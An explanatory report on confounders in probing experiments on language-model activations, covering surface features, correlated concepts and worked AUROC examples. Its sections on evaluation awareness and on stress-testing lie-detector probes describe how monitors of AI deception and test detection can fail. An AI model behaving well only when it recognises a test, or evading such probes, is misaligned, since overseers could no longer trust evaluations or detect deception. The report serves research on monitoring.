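# Confounders in experiments that probe the internals of language models

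## What a probing experiment measures and what a confounder is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. In the process, it produces many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to find out what the model represents, such as whether a statement is false or a film review is favourable. A main tool is the probing experiment, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a property of the text from the intermediate numbers. If the classifier predicts well, the numbers contain information correlated with the property. A confounder is anything other than the property itself that could explain why the classifier predicts well.

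### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, with a few thousand entries in a mid-sized model. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in every sentence.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector at layer l is

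hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

where a is the attention part's contribution and f the feed-forward part's. The vector h is the token's activation at that layer. After a few layers the activation for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes information as preserved and refined with depth. That includes dull information, such as which word stood at this position.

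After the last layer the model compares the final token's activation with one vector u for every token in the vocabulary, the unembedding. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, an operation written u · h. The softmax formula turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

P(next token = t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σᵥ exp(uᵥ · h)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, and h here is the last activation after rescaling. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model gives most of the probability to "Paris".

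### Three measurements

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. Each text yields one activation per token, so the researcher keeps only the last one or averages over all of them. Logistic regression then fits weights w and an offset b in

P(positive | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

so that texts with a positive label receive high probabilities and the others low ones. The weights amount to a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a text by how far its activation lies along that direction. The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. It is simply

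θ = μ₊ − μ₋

the average activation of the positive texts minus the average of the negative ones, and the score of a new text is θ · h.

Most probing papers report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly inverted one. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy depends on a cut-off score. Logistic regression centres its scores at zero but the raw difference-of-means method does not, so no single cut-off suits both methods.

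The second measurement compares two vectors, for example the embeddings of two words. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. It also serves to compare probes, sometimes with an awkward result. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked for the direction that separates cases where a model follows its system instructions from cases where it follows the user. Logistic regression and difference of means both separated the two groups cleanly, yet the absolute cosine between their directions averaged 0.069 across layers. Two nearly perpendicular directions did the same job.

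The CS 221M lecture slides *Probes inspecting the inner workings of neural networks* show how this can happen with a classroom example. Students who pass a final exam tend to have higher grades and to have handed in more assignments, and the two are correlated. A logistic regression on both can find a direction that points towards higher grades and *fewer* assignments, because that direction best separates the students who pass from those who fail. The difference between the two groups' means points towards higher grades and more assignments. The professor can't learn from either direction what to change so that more students pass.

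Token probability is the third measurement. A researcher might append "Overall, the film was" to a review and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next token. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula, the shared denominator cancels:

log P(good) − log P(bad) = (u_good − u_bad) · h

So this comparison, like a probe's output, is a score along a direction in the activations, but its direction comes from the model's output weights instead of labelled examples.

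### A sentiment probe on film reviews

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive by star rating, and trains a probe to predict sentiment from a model's activations at a middle layer. Of the positive reviews, 90 percent are long, compared with 10 percent of the negative ones. The probe does very well, but it may be detecting length, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the model represents sentiment.

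A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from the topic and the author to the label, which is the star rating, and to the text, because topic and author affect both its wording and its length. For example, fans of a long fantasy saga tend to like the new instalment and to have a lot to write about it. Another arrow runs from the text to the activation, since the model computes the activation only from the text, and a last arrow runs from the activation to the probe's score. No arrow joins the label and the activation. They correlate only because topic and author affect both, and this effect reaches the activation through words of praise and blame and through length.

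The way data is collected can create such a correlation even where writing habits do not. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which uses product reviews as its example, allows for correlations from both a common cause and a selection effect. *CausaLM* (2020) deliberately created correlations between topic and sentiment just by deleting some reviews.

We can compare three scores that a probe might have learned. Let S be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and let L be 1 for a long review and 0 for a short one.

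| Reviews | Number | Sentiment only: S | Mixture: S + 0.8L | Length only: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, long | 450 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| positive, short | 50 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| negative, long | 50 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| negative, short | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC for sentiment | | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

A score that ignores sentiment reaches 0.90, which many papers would count as a success. The mixture of sentiment and length in the middle column is more troubling. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that for any weight on L between 0 and 1, every positive review scores at least 1 and every negative one scores less than 1, so the ranking is perfect. On a fresh sample with length balanced across the classes, the AUROC of the length-only score would fall to 0.5, but that of the mixture would still be 1. The mixture's dependence on length shows only when someone changes the length of a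 review without changing its sentiment and sees that the score changes.

Klein ran a similar experiment on Amazon product reviews, with first-person wording ("I", "my") instead of length. In natural reviews, such wording is unrelated to sentiment, occurring in 66 percent of negative reviews and 68 percent of positive ones. Klein resampled the training data so that wording and sentiment matched 90 percent of the time, then trained many probes on the activations of two models. Among probes statistically tied with the best, whose AUROC was 0.993 for Qwen2.5-7B, adding or removing a first-person reference moved the sentiment score by 11 to 22 percent of the gap between the two classes. When the training data had no such correlation, the net shift for the most accurate probes stayed within 8 percent. A language model proposed the edits, and the same model and a second one checked them, so a few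 edits may have changed more than they should. Still, the difference in results between the two training sets is hard to explain except by the correlation.

Length is a plausible alternative explanation for the probe's accuracy. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how to make models keep to a requested length, regressed response length on the activations at each layer and found that the length of the text so far could be predicted even from shallow layers. So the film-review activations very probably carry length, and they may well carry sentiment too. The researcher can't tell from the probe's accuracy which of the two it reflects.

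### Two senses of the word

In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate although neither affects the other. Specialists have not settled the details of this definition. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) point out in *On the definition of a confounder* that an older textbook criterion counts any prior variable associated with both exposure and outcome, and that controlling for some of these variables introduces bias instead of removing it.

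By the strict definition, the confounders in the film-review case are the topic and the author, which affect both the star rating and the activation. They affect the activation through the review's length. Length itself is not a confounder because it does not cause the star rating.

Probing researchers use the word "confounder" more loosely, as do neuroscientists who decode mental states from brain scans with similar methods. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, count as a confound any variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target and is reflected in the data. Their example is a classifier that predicts a person's gender from a brain scan. Men's intracranial volume is on average about 15 percent larger, so the classifier may succeed using size alone and reveal nothing about local brain structure.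 This doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct predictions, so whether a variable counts as a confound depends on the research question. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the word in the same way when it treats the likelihood of a statement as a potential confounder of its truth.

From here on, this report uses "confounder" in the wider sense of any alternative source of the result. This includes things that are not variables in the text, such as a classifier flexible enough to memorise its training examples.

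### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference, sorts questions into three rungs, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sets out in a table. Association questions are about what we can learn about Y from seeing X, written P(y | x), such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Intervention questions are about what happens to Y if someone sets X, written P(y | do(x)), such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that has already happened would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether my headache would have gone away even if I hadn't taken the aspirin.

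*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from one rung almost always leave questions on higher rungs undetermined. For example, adding a million film reviews to the researcher's first thousand would not help answer a higher-rung question if the new reviews had the same correlation between length and rating.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability. They place probing on the first rung because the researcher only observes. In their example, a sentiment probe reaches 92 percent accuracy at layer 12. This result supports the claim "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12" but not the claim "the model represents sentiment at layer 12", since the information may be present without the model using it.

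Activation patching belongs on the second rung. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was TRUE or FALSE. They also stored the activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time swapping in one stored activation at one token and one layer, and recorded how far the balance between TRUE and FALSE moved. The swaps that mattered were over the city name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. Such an experiment shows that changing those activations changes the answer on the prompts tested. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it does not rule out other routes through the network that could do the same.

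Causal abstraction is more ambitious. The researcher writes down a small causal model of the task, for instance "the wording fixes an overall sentiment, and the sentiment fixes the recommendation", and matches each variable to a part of the activation. The researcher then swaps one of those parts between two reviews and checks whether the output changes as the small model predicts. Joshi and colleagues place this test below the third rung, that of counterfactuals, because it checks a regularity over many pairs of inputs. A true counterfactual would require inferring the background conditions of one particular run, holding them fixed, changing one thing and working out the result. Their classification is debatable, because a network without random sampling has no hidden background conditions, and rerunning a prompt with one activation altered does show what that run would have produced. It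 is harder to work out what the output would have been if the model had represented the same review as negative, because the researcher must already know which part of the activation represents sentiment and nothing else.

The same paper includes a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5 percent of the claims with a valid score, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached, typically through verbs such as "encodes". The share falls to 47 percent if purely conventional phrases do not count. Language models did most of the grading, and the survey did not test whether the findings were wrong.

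### Where confounders enter

Much of this criticism is older than today's models. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, collected the complaints of the preceding years. Probing scores meant little without baselines or controls, such as a test on random labels. The choice of classifier affected the outcome. A correlation between activation and property left open whether the model used the property. Datasets were imperfect stand-ins for the tasks they represented, and researchers could find only properties they had thought of in advance. Belinkov's subject was the probe, but embedding distances, token probabilities and interventions have their own rival explanations. Confounders can enter at seven levels:

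- the texts, when classes differ in length, format or source;
- correlated concepts, when truth, for example, goes together with likelihood;
- the probe and the raw input, when a classifier could succeed without anything the model has learned;
- geometry, when distances and angles reflect word frequency or a few dominant dimensions;
- probabilities, when a token is likely for reasons unrelated to the question;
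- the analyst's choices of prompt, layer and metric;
- interventions, when a change meant for one property alters others as well.

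## Surface features of the texts: format, length and source

Researchers usually take the positive and negative examples in a probing dataset from different sources, such as exam questions from a benchmark and requests from a log of chatbot conversations. The two classes then differ in the property the researcher wants to study, but also in surface features, which can be detected without understanding the text, such as layout, length and vocabulary. A probe can separate the classes by any of these features, as it could by length in the film reviews.

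Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment), has repeatedly run into this problem. A safety test is worthless if the model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They paired questions about whether the model knew it was being evaluated with the answers "yes" and "no", and computed the difference-of-means direction between the two answers. They then tried this direction on benchmark questions and real user requests. On a standard test set it reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They concluded that spurious correlations did not explain the result.

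These two crude features are a weak baseline, though. Noël found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) that word counts alone separate the same test set with a score of 0.993. Nguyen and colleagues themselves noticed that users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems got test-like scores.

### A worked example

A test set might contain 100 prompts from tests and 100 from deployment. Some have a benchmark layout, such as a question with lettered options, and the rest are free-form. In a confounded version of the set, 95 of the prompts from tests have the benchmark layout, but only 5 of those from deployment do. In a crossed version, 50 prompts from each source have it.

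One probe's score is F, the surface feature, with a cut-off of 0.5. Another probe's score is 2F + C, where C is the concept, with a cut-off of 1.5. The second score combines the two, as with sentiment and length in the film reviews, but gives the surface feature twice the weight of the concept.

| Test set | F: accuracy | F: AUROC | 2F + C: accuracy | 2F + C: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confounded | 95% | 0.95 | 95% | 0.998 |
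| crossed | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |

The AUROC for F is the probability that F scores a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, with ties counting half. In the confounded set, the test prompt has the benchmark layout and the deployment prompt does not with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The two tie with probability 0.095, so the AUROC is 0.9025 + 0.095/2 = 0.95. In the crossed set, the same calculation gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

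The second probe also classifies exactly half the crossed prompts correctly, even though its score depends partly on context. Layout affects the score more than context does, so every prompt with a benchmark layout scores above the cut-off. Within either layout, however, the probe ranks every test prompt above every deployment prompt. Chance accuracy on a crossed set therefore shows that layout dominates the score, but not whether the score also reflects anything else.

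### Crossing layout with context

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026), Devbunova built a crossed dataset of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU and ARC, two collections of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The free-form test prompts were the first turns of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations. The free-form deployment prompts were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. For the deployment prompts in benchmark format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT requests as benchmark items.

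Devbunova first had to match the prompts for length, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of similar length on each side. Only the two cells on which the usual kind of probe trains were matched this way. The rewritten requests were still slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

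DeepSeek-V3 first sorted each request by which of the three benchmarks it could fit, if any, and then rewrote the suitable ones, for example as a question with four options. It was instructed not to include solutions or mention a test. Some rewrites still contained an answer, for instance in a filled-in "Answer:" field, and Devbunova removed these.

Two logistic regression probes then read the activation of the last token. The usual one trained on benchmark questions against ShareGPT messages, and the other on all four cells. At layer 24 they labelled the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

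| Prompts | Source | Usual probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| test, benchmark layout | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| test, free-form | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| deployment, free-form | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| deployment, benchmark layout | rewritten ShareGPT | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe relied on layout. The share of rewritten requests it labelled as evaluation hardly changed between layers 8 and 31. Tone does not seem to explain this result, because when DeepSeek-V3 made the requests formal and impersonal but left them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

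The leaked answers had hidden part of the effect. The usual probe labelled only 55 to 70 percent of the rewritten requests as evaluation before the cleanup, and 94 to 95 percent afterwards. Benchmark questions normally stop before the answer, so a filled-in answer presumably made the rewrites look less like them. If Devbunova had not read the rewrites, the probe would have seemed considerably less dependent on layout than it was.

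Devbunova reports labels at a cut-off, and both scores in the worked example would give much the same pattern of labels, so the usual probe may also respond slightly to context. Whether 94.5 percent is an error rate is also debatable, because the model sees only the text, and a person shown a ShareGPT request rewritten as a four-option question would call it a test item too. Layout is decent evidence of a test, but a probe that responds to layout gives no reason to think that the model represents anything beyond layout.

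### Did the second probe learn context or sources?

Devbunova concludes that the four-cell probe learned the underlying concept, because layout no longer predicted the label in its training data. But the source still predicted the label, because every MuTual line was labelled a test prompt and every machine-rewritten item was labelled a deployment prompt. The probe was evaluated on a random fifth of the same data, so the evaluation prompts came from the same sources.

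A linear score can get all four cells right without any information about context. Let M be 1 for text that resembles a MuTual dialogue and R be 1 for text with traces of DeepSeek-V3's rewriting, and take

score = F + 2M − 2R

The benchmark questions score 1, the MuTual lines 2, the ShareGPT messages 0 and the rewritten requests −1. With a cut-off of 0.5, every label is correct.

The MuTual result supports this explanation. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue, which she calls an approximation. This removed the reasoning task that made the dialogue a test item and left only the opening line of a conversation. The probe labeled 100 percent of these lines as evaluation, so it is more likely to have picked up the style of MuTual than a sense of being tested.

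Prompts from new sources would settle the matter, because the two explanations predict different labels for them:

- For free-form test questions from somewhere other than MuTual, a context probe should answer "evaluation". The source score above is 0, which means deployment.
- For exam-style questions that real users typed in themselves, a context probe should answer "deployment", while the source score is 1.
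- For benchmark questions that DeepSeek-V3 has rewritten in the same way as the ShareGPT requests, a context probe should still answer "evaluation", while the source score is −1.

Devbunova ran one test on new sources, for a different purpose. It used 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, benchmarks of harmful requests that check whether models refuse. Both probes labelled every prompt as deployment, which Devbunova takes as a warning against using such probes as safety monitors. The result also counts against the four-cell probe. If coming from a benchmark puts a prompt in the evaluation class, as it did for the MuTual lines, that probe was wrong every time. However, many of these requests resemble what a malicious user might type, so their text may offer little sign of a test.

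Better deployment data exists for coding agents. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses records of the institute's staff using Claude Code. Because the tasks come from real use, evaluators can distinguish differences caused by the task from those caused by the simulated environment.

### Later studies of evaluation awareness

In June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues reused Devbunova's prompts on a wider range of models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They first asked the models to judge whether a prompt came from an evaluation. The AUROC of Google's Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on Devbunova's crossed prompts. The model correctly classified over 90 percent of the test items with a benchmark layout, but almost none of the deployment requests with that layout. The best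 of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622.

They also tested probes on ten Gemma models, building the probes from contrasting pairs of prompts, as Nguyen and colleagues did. These probes therefore could not have learned Devbunova's sources. The AUROC at each model's best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75, but picking the best of several dozen layers raises the score even when there is no signal. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.60. Any trace of context in these activations is much fainter than the four-cell probe's results suggest.

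In the same study, the researchers nevertheless argue that the models have a representation of evaluation that does not depend on format. Their main evidence is a logistic regression probe on Gemma2-9B-Instruct, trained on the standard test set that Noël examined. When they altered held-out prompts, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. However, the alterations only added text and left the original items unchanged. One appended a demand for an answer in a structured data format, and the others put a notice about testing in front of the prompt. One class in this set consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, so the probe could still use the layout and vocabulary of the items. The result shows that the probe still works when text is added, but to show independence from format, the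 researchers would have to change the format of the items themselves.

Careful training data does not solve the problem if the test data is still confounded. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a direction from 16 matched pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair presented as coming from a real user and the other from an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the direction separated user requests in WildChat, a log of real conversations, from items in MASK, a benchmark of honesty. The AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 in all six models. A random direction did worse, but this comparison cannot distinguish a direction that tracks evaluation from one that happens to correlate with the layout of MASK items.

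### Vocabulary and source in other datasets

Probes for harmful requests can also rely on surface features of the text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98 percent on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but one probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.4 percent to 7.5 percent when tested on HarmBench, a dataset not used in its training. A classifier that counted words and short word sequences, with no access to the model, was 84 to 100 percent accurate on the original datasets.

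The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful, and their accuracy was only 8 to 37 percent. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes had evidently learned how people phrase requests in harmfulness benchmarks. The models may still represent harm, but phrasing was an easier cue for the probes to learn from these training sets.

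In some collections, a text's source can fully determine its label. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn, training probes on the other 28 and testing them on the one held out. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across random splits of the pooled data. Only seven of the datasets contained both classes. For the other 22, a probe could predict the label by identifying the dataset.

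Even a text classifier can score higher when its training and test texts come from the same source. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reexamined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations. A classifier that saw only short character and word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98 accuracy, about the same as the published probes. When its training conversations came from GPT-3.5 and its test conversations from Llama-2-Chat, it reached only 0.76 to 0.90. So part of what looked like information about users was specific to one set of generated conversations.

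A study of language learners' essays shows how much a change of source can cost when the property is a matter of degree. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, collected 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay had a proficiency level on the European scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They trained five kinds of probe on the activations of seven models, and scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa:

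κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here O is the number of essays with true level i and predicted level j, and E is the number expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and a two-level error carries four times the penalty of a one-level error. A baseline predicted the level from only the essay's length and its average sentence and word lengths.

| Test essays | Probes, average κ | Surface baseline, κ |
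|---|---|---|
| from the training corpora | 0.587 | 0.446 |
| from a corpus left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 |

The probes lost about a third of their score on an unfamiliar corpus, and their lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The mix of levels in each corpus may explain the drop. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 were at level A2 or B1, whereas one English corpus had only one essay below B1. A probe that detects Italian can therefore predict the level fairly well without any information about how well the learner writes.

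Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes overfitted to features of the corpora, such as language and topic. That is probably right, but part of the drop in performance may have come from differences in how the essays were labeled. Three raters graded the Arabic essays, crowdsourced comparisons determined the levels in one English corpus, and the labels in one Portuguese corpus were the levels of the learners' courses. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would score lower when the labeling standard changes. Only English and Portuguese had two corpora each, so leaving out any of the other five corpora meant testing the probe on a language absent from its training essays. A low score there could equally mean that the model represents proficiency differently in each language.

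## Concepts that occur together: the case of truth probes

A researcher can match true and false sentences closely for length, vocabulary and layout. "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" follow the same template, and a long list of such sentences can mention each country about equally often in the true and false groups. The two groups still differ in ways other than truth. A language model gives the true sentences higher probability, most people would accept them, and an assistant trained to be honest is supposed to produce them. The model may represent each of these properties, and a probe that tracks any one of them will look like a truth probe on such data.

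### The first truth probes

A language model's output is poor evidence of what it represents as true, since the model may be repeating a misconception or playing a character. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell therefore trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. The statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and they tested each network on a topic left out of its training. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and reached an average accuracy of 0.83 at the best layer of Llama 2 7B.

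*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested probes of this kind on sentences containing "not". The probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific statements, but only 37 to 41 percent accurate on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes did worse than guessing. They had probably learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53 and 60 percent.

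A statement's likelihood can correlate with its truth, but negation can reverse the correlation. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for the same statements with "not", because "France" remains the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". For translations of Spanish words, it was 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain city statements was roughly opposite to the one for negated statements, and the two aligned only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like the close association of "Paris" with "France", and later layers something nearer to truth.

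Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text did worse than chance on statements where likelihood and truth were opposed. Truth probes trained on both plain and negated statements generalised well in the larger models. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain how those truth probes work.

Servedio and colleagues kept the sentences affirmative and made the false ones plausible. Azaria and Mitchell had replaced words at random, which produced claims like "zebras fly." Servedio and colleagues sampled only false statements whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, was at most 10 percent higher than that of the true statement. The accuracy of probes trained on the original statements fell from 0.83 to 0.74. Implausibility seems to explain some of the probes' original success, though most of their accuracy remained.

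Probes trained and tested on the model's own answers to trivia questions reached only 0.59. This figure is harder to interpret because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. They took the mixed answers as a sign that the model knew the answer but tended to err. The model may instead have been guessing, in which case it had little knowledge of the truth for a probe to detect.

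Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem that better sampling doesn't solve. Researchers can only train on sentences they can label with confidence, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about politics or motives. Among the remaining sentences, the true ones are also easy to verify, commonly believed and found in textbooks, so a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would get the same labels right. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with their data.

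### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to avoid labels altogether. They turned each question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe p that minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

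summed over all questions. The squared bracket is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term penalises the trivial solution of answering 0.5 every time. The method rests on the assumption that few features other than truth have this consistency.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions fruit and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

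The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They added a sentence to prompts about film reviews, saying at random that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. The result of the search depends on what is most prominent in the activations, which can be another person's opinion rather than the answer.

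### Fifteen personas that deny facts

Role-play can separate truth from the concepts that usually accompany it. When a model follows an instruction to play a flat-earther, its false answers are likely outputs that comply with the instruction and fit the character's beliefs. Maximilian von Klinski and three colleagues used such answers to test lie-detection probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026).

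They wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five exist in the real world, such as an astrologer. Five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once in character. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said the evidence confirmed it was real, and the conspiracy theorist said the government had obviously faked it. They used Llama to check that the two answers clearly disagreed, and von Klinski reviewed the results by hand. This left 1,486 questions, each answered twice by three models, for a total of 8,916 responses.

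The team then evaluated probes built from eight earlier training recipes, one of them in two versions. On Llama's responses, most scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well just by telling the prompts apart. Some of the recipes' training data had the same flaw.

The shared-persona test placed both answers after the persona prompt, as if the conspiracy theorist had also given the assistant's answer, so the system prompt does not indicate which answer is true. One of the probes, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the activation at the model's yes or no when the model is asked "Did you lie?" after an answer. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

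Probes might perform poorly on answers that the model would not have given in that context. As a control, the researchers placed both answers after the *assistant* prompt, where the false answer is the one the model would not have given. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, and seven of the nine earlier probes performed better than they had after the persona prompt.

Even with the shared prompt, the true answers sound like an assistant and the false ones like a zealot, so a good score may partly reflect this difference in tone.

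### Reversing one correlation at a time

After a persona prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one, disobeys the prompt and contradicts the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test set for each of these concepts, in which truth is anti-correlated with it:

- **Likelihood** (200 answers). The prompt contains many rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, nearly all of them answered wrongly. In the final round, the false answer is more probable than the true one in every pair.
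- **Persona belief** (200 answers). The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora. The true answer, 42, contradicts Nora's belief.
- **Compliance** (400 answers). The system prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]". Other items ask for round brackets, so the shape of the bracket gives nothing away.

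The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| the same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| facts after "be honest" or "be untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
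| facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| stories with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after an answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| true and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
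| the researchers' new recipe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and all but one scored below 0.4 on compliance. The exception, trained on "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on compliance but tended to rank answers in the wrong order on the original responses and on persona belief, so its high score is weak evidence of success.

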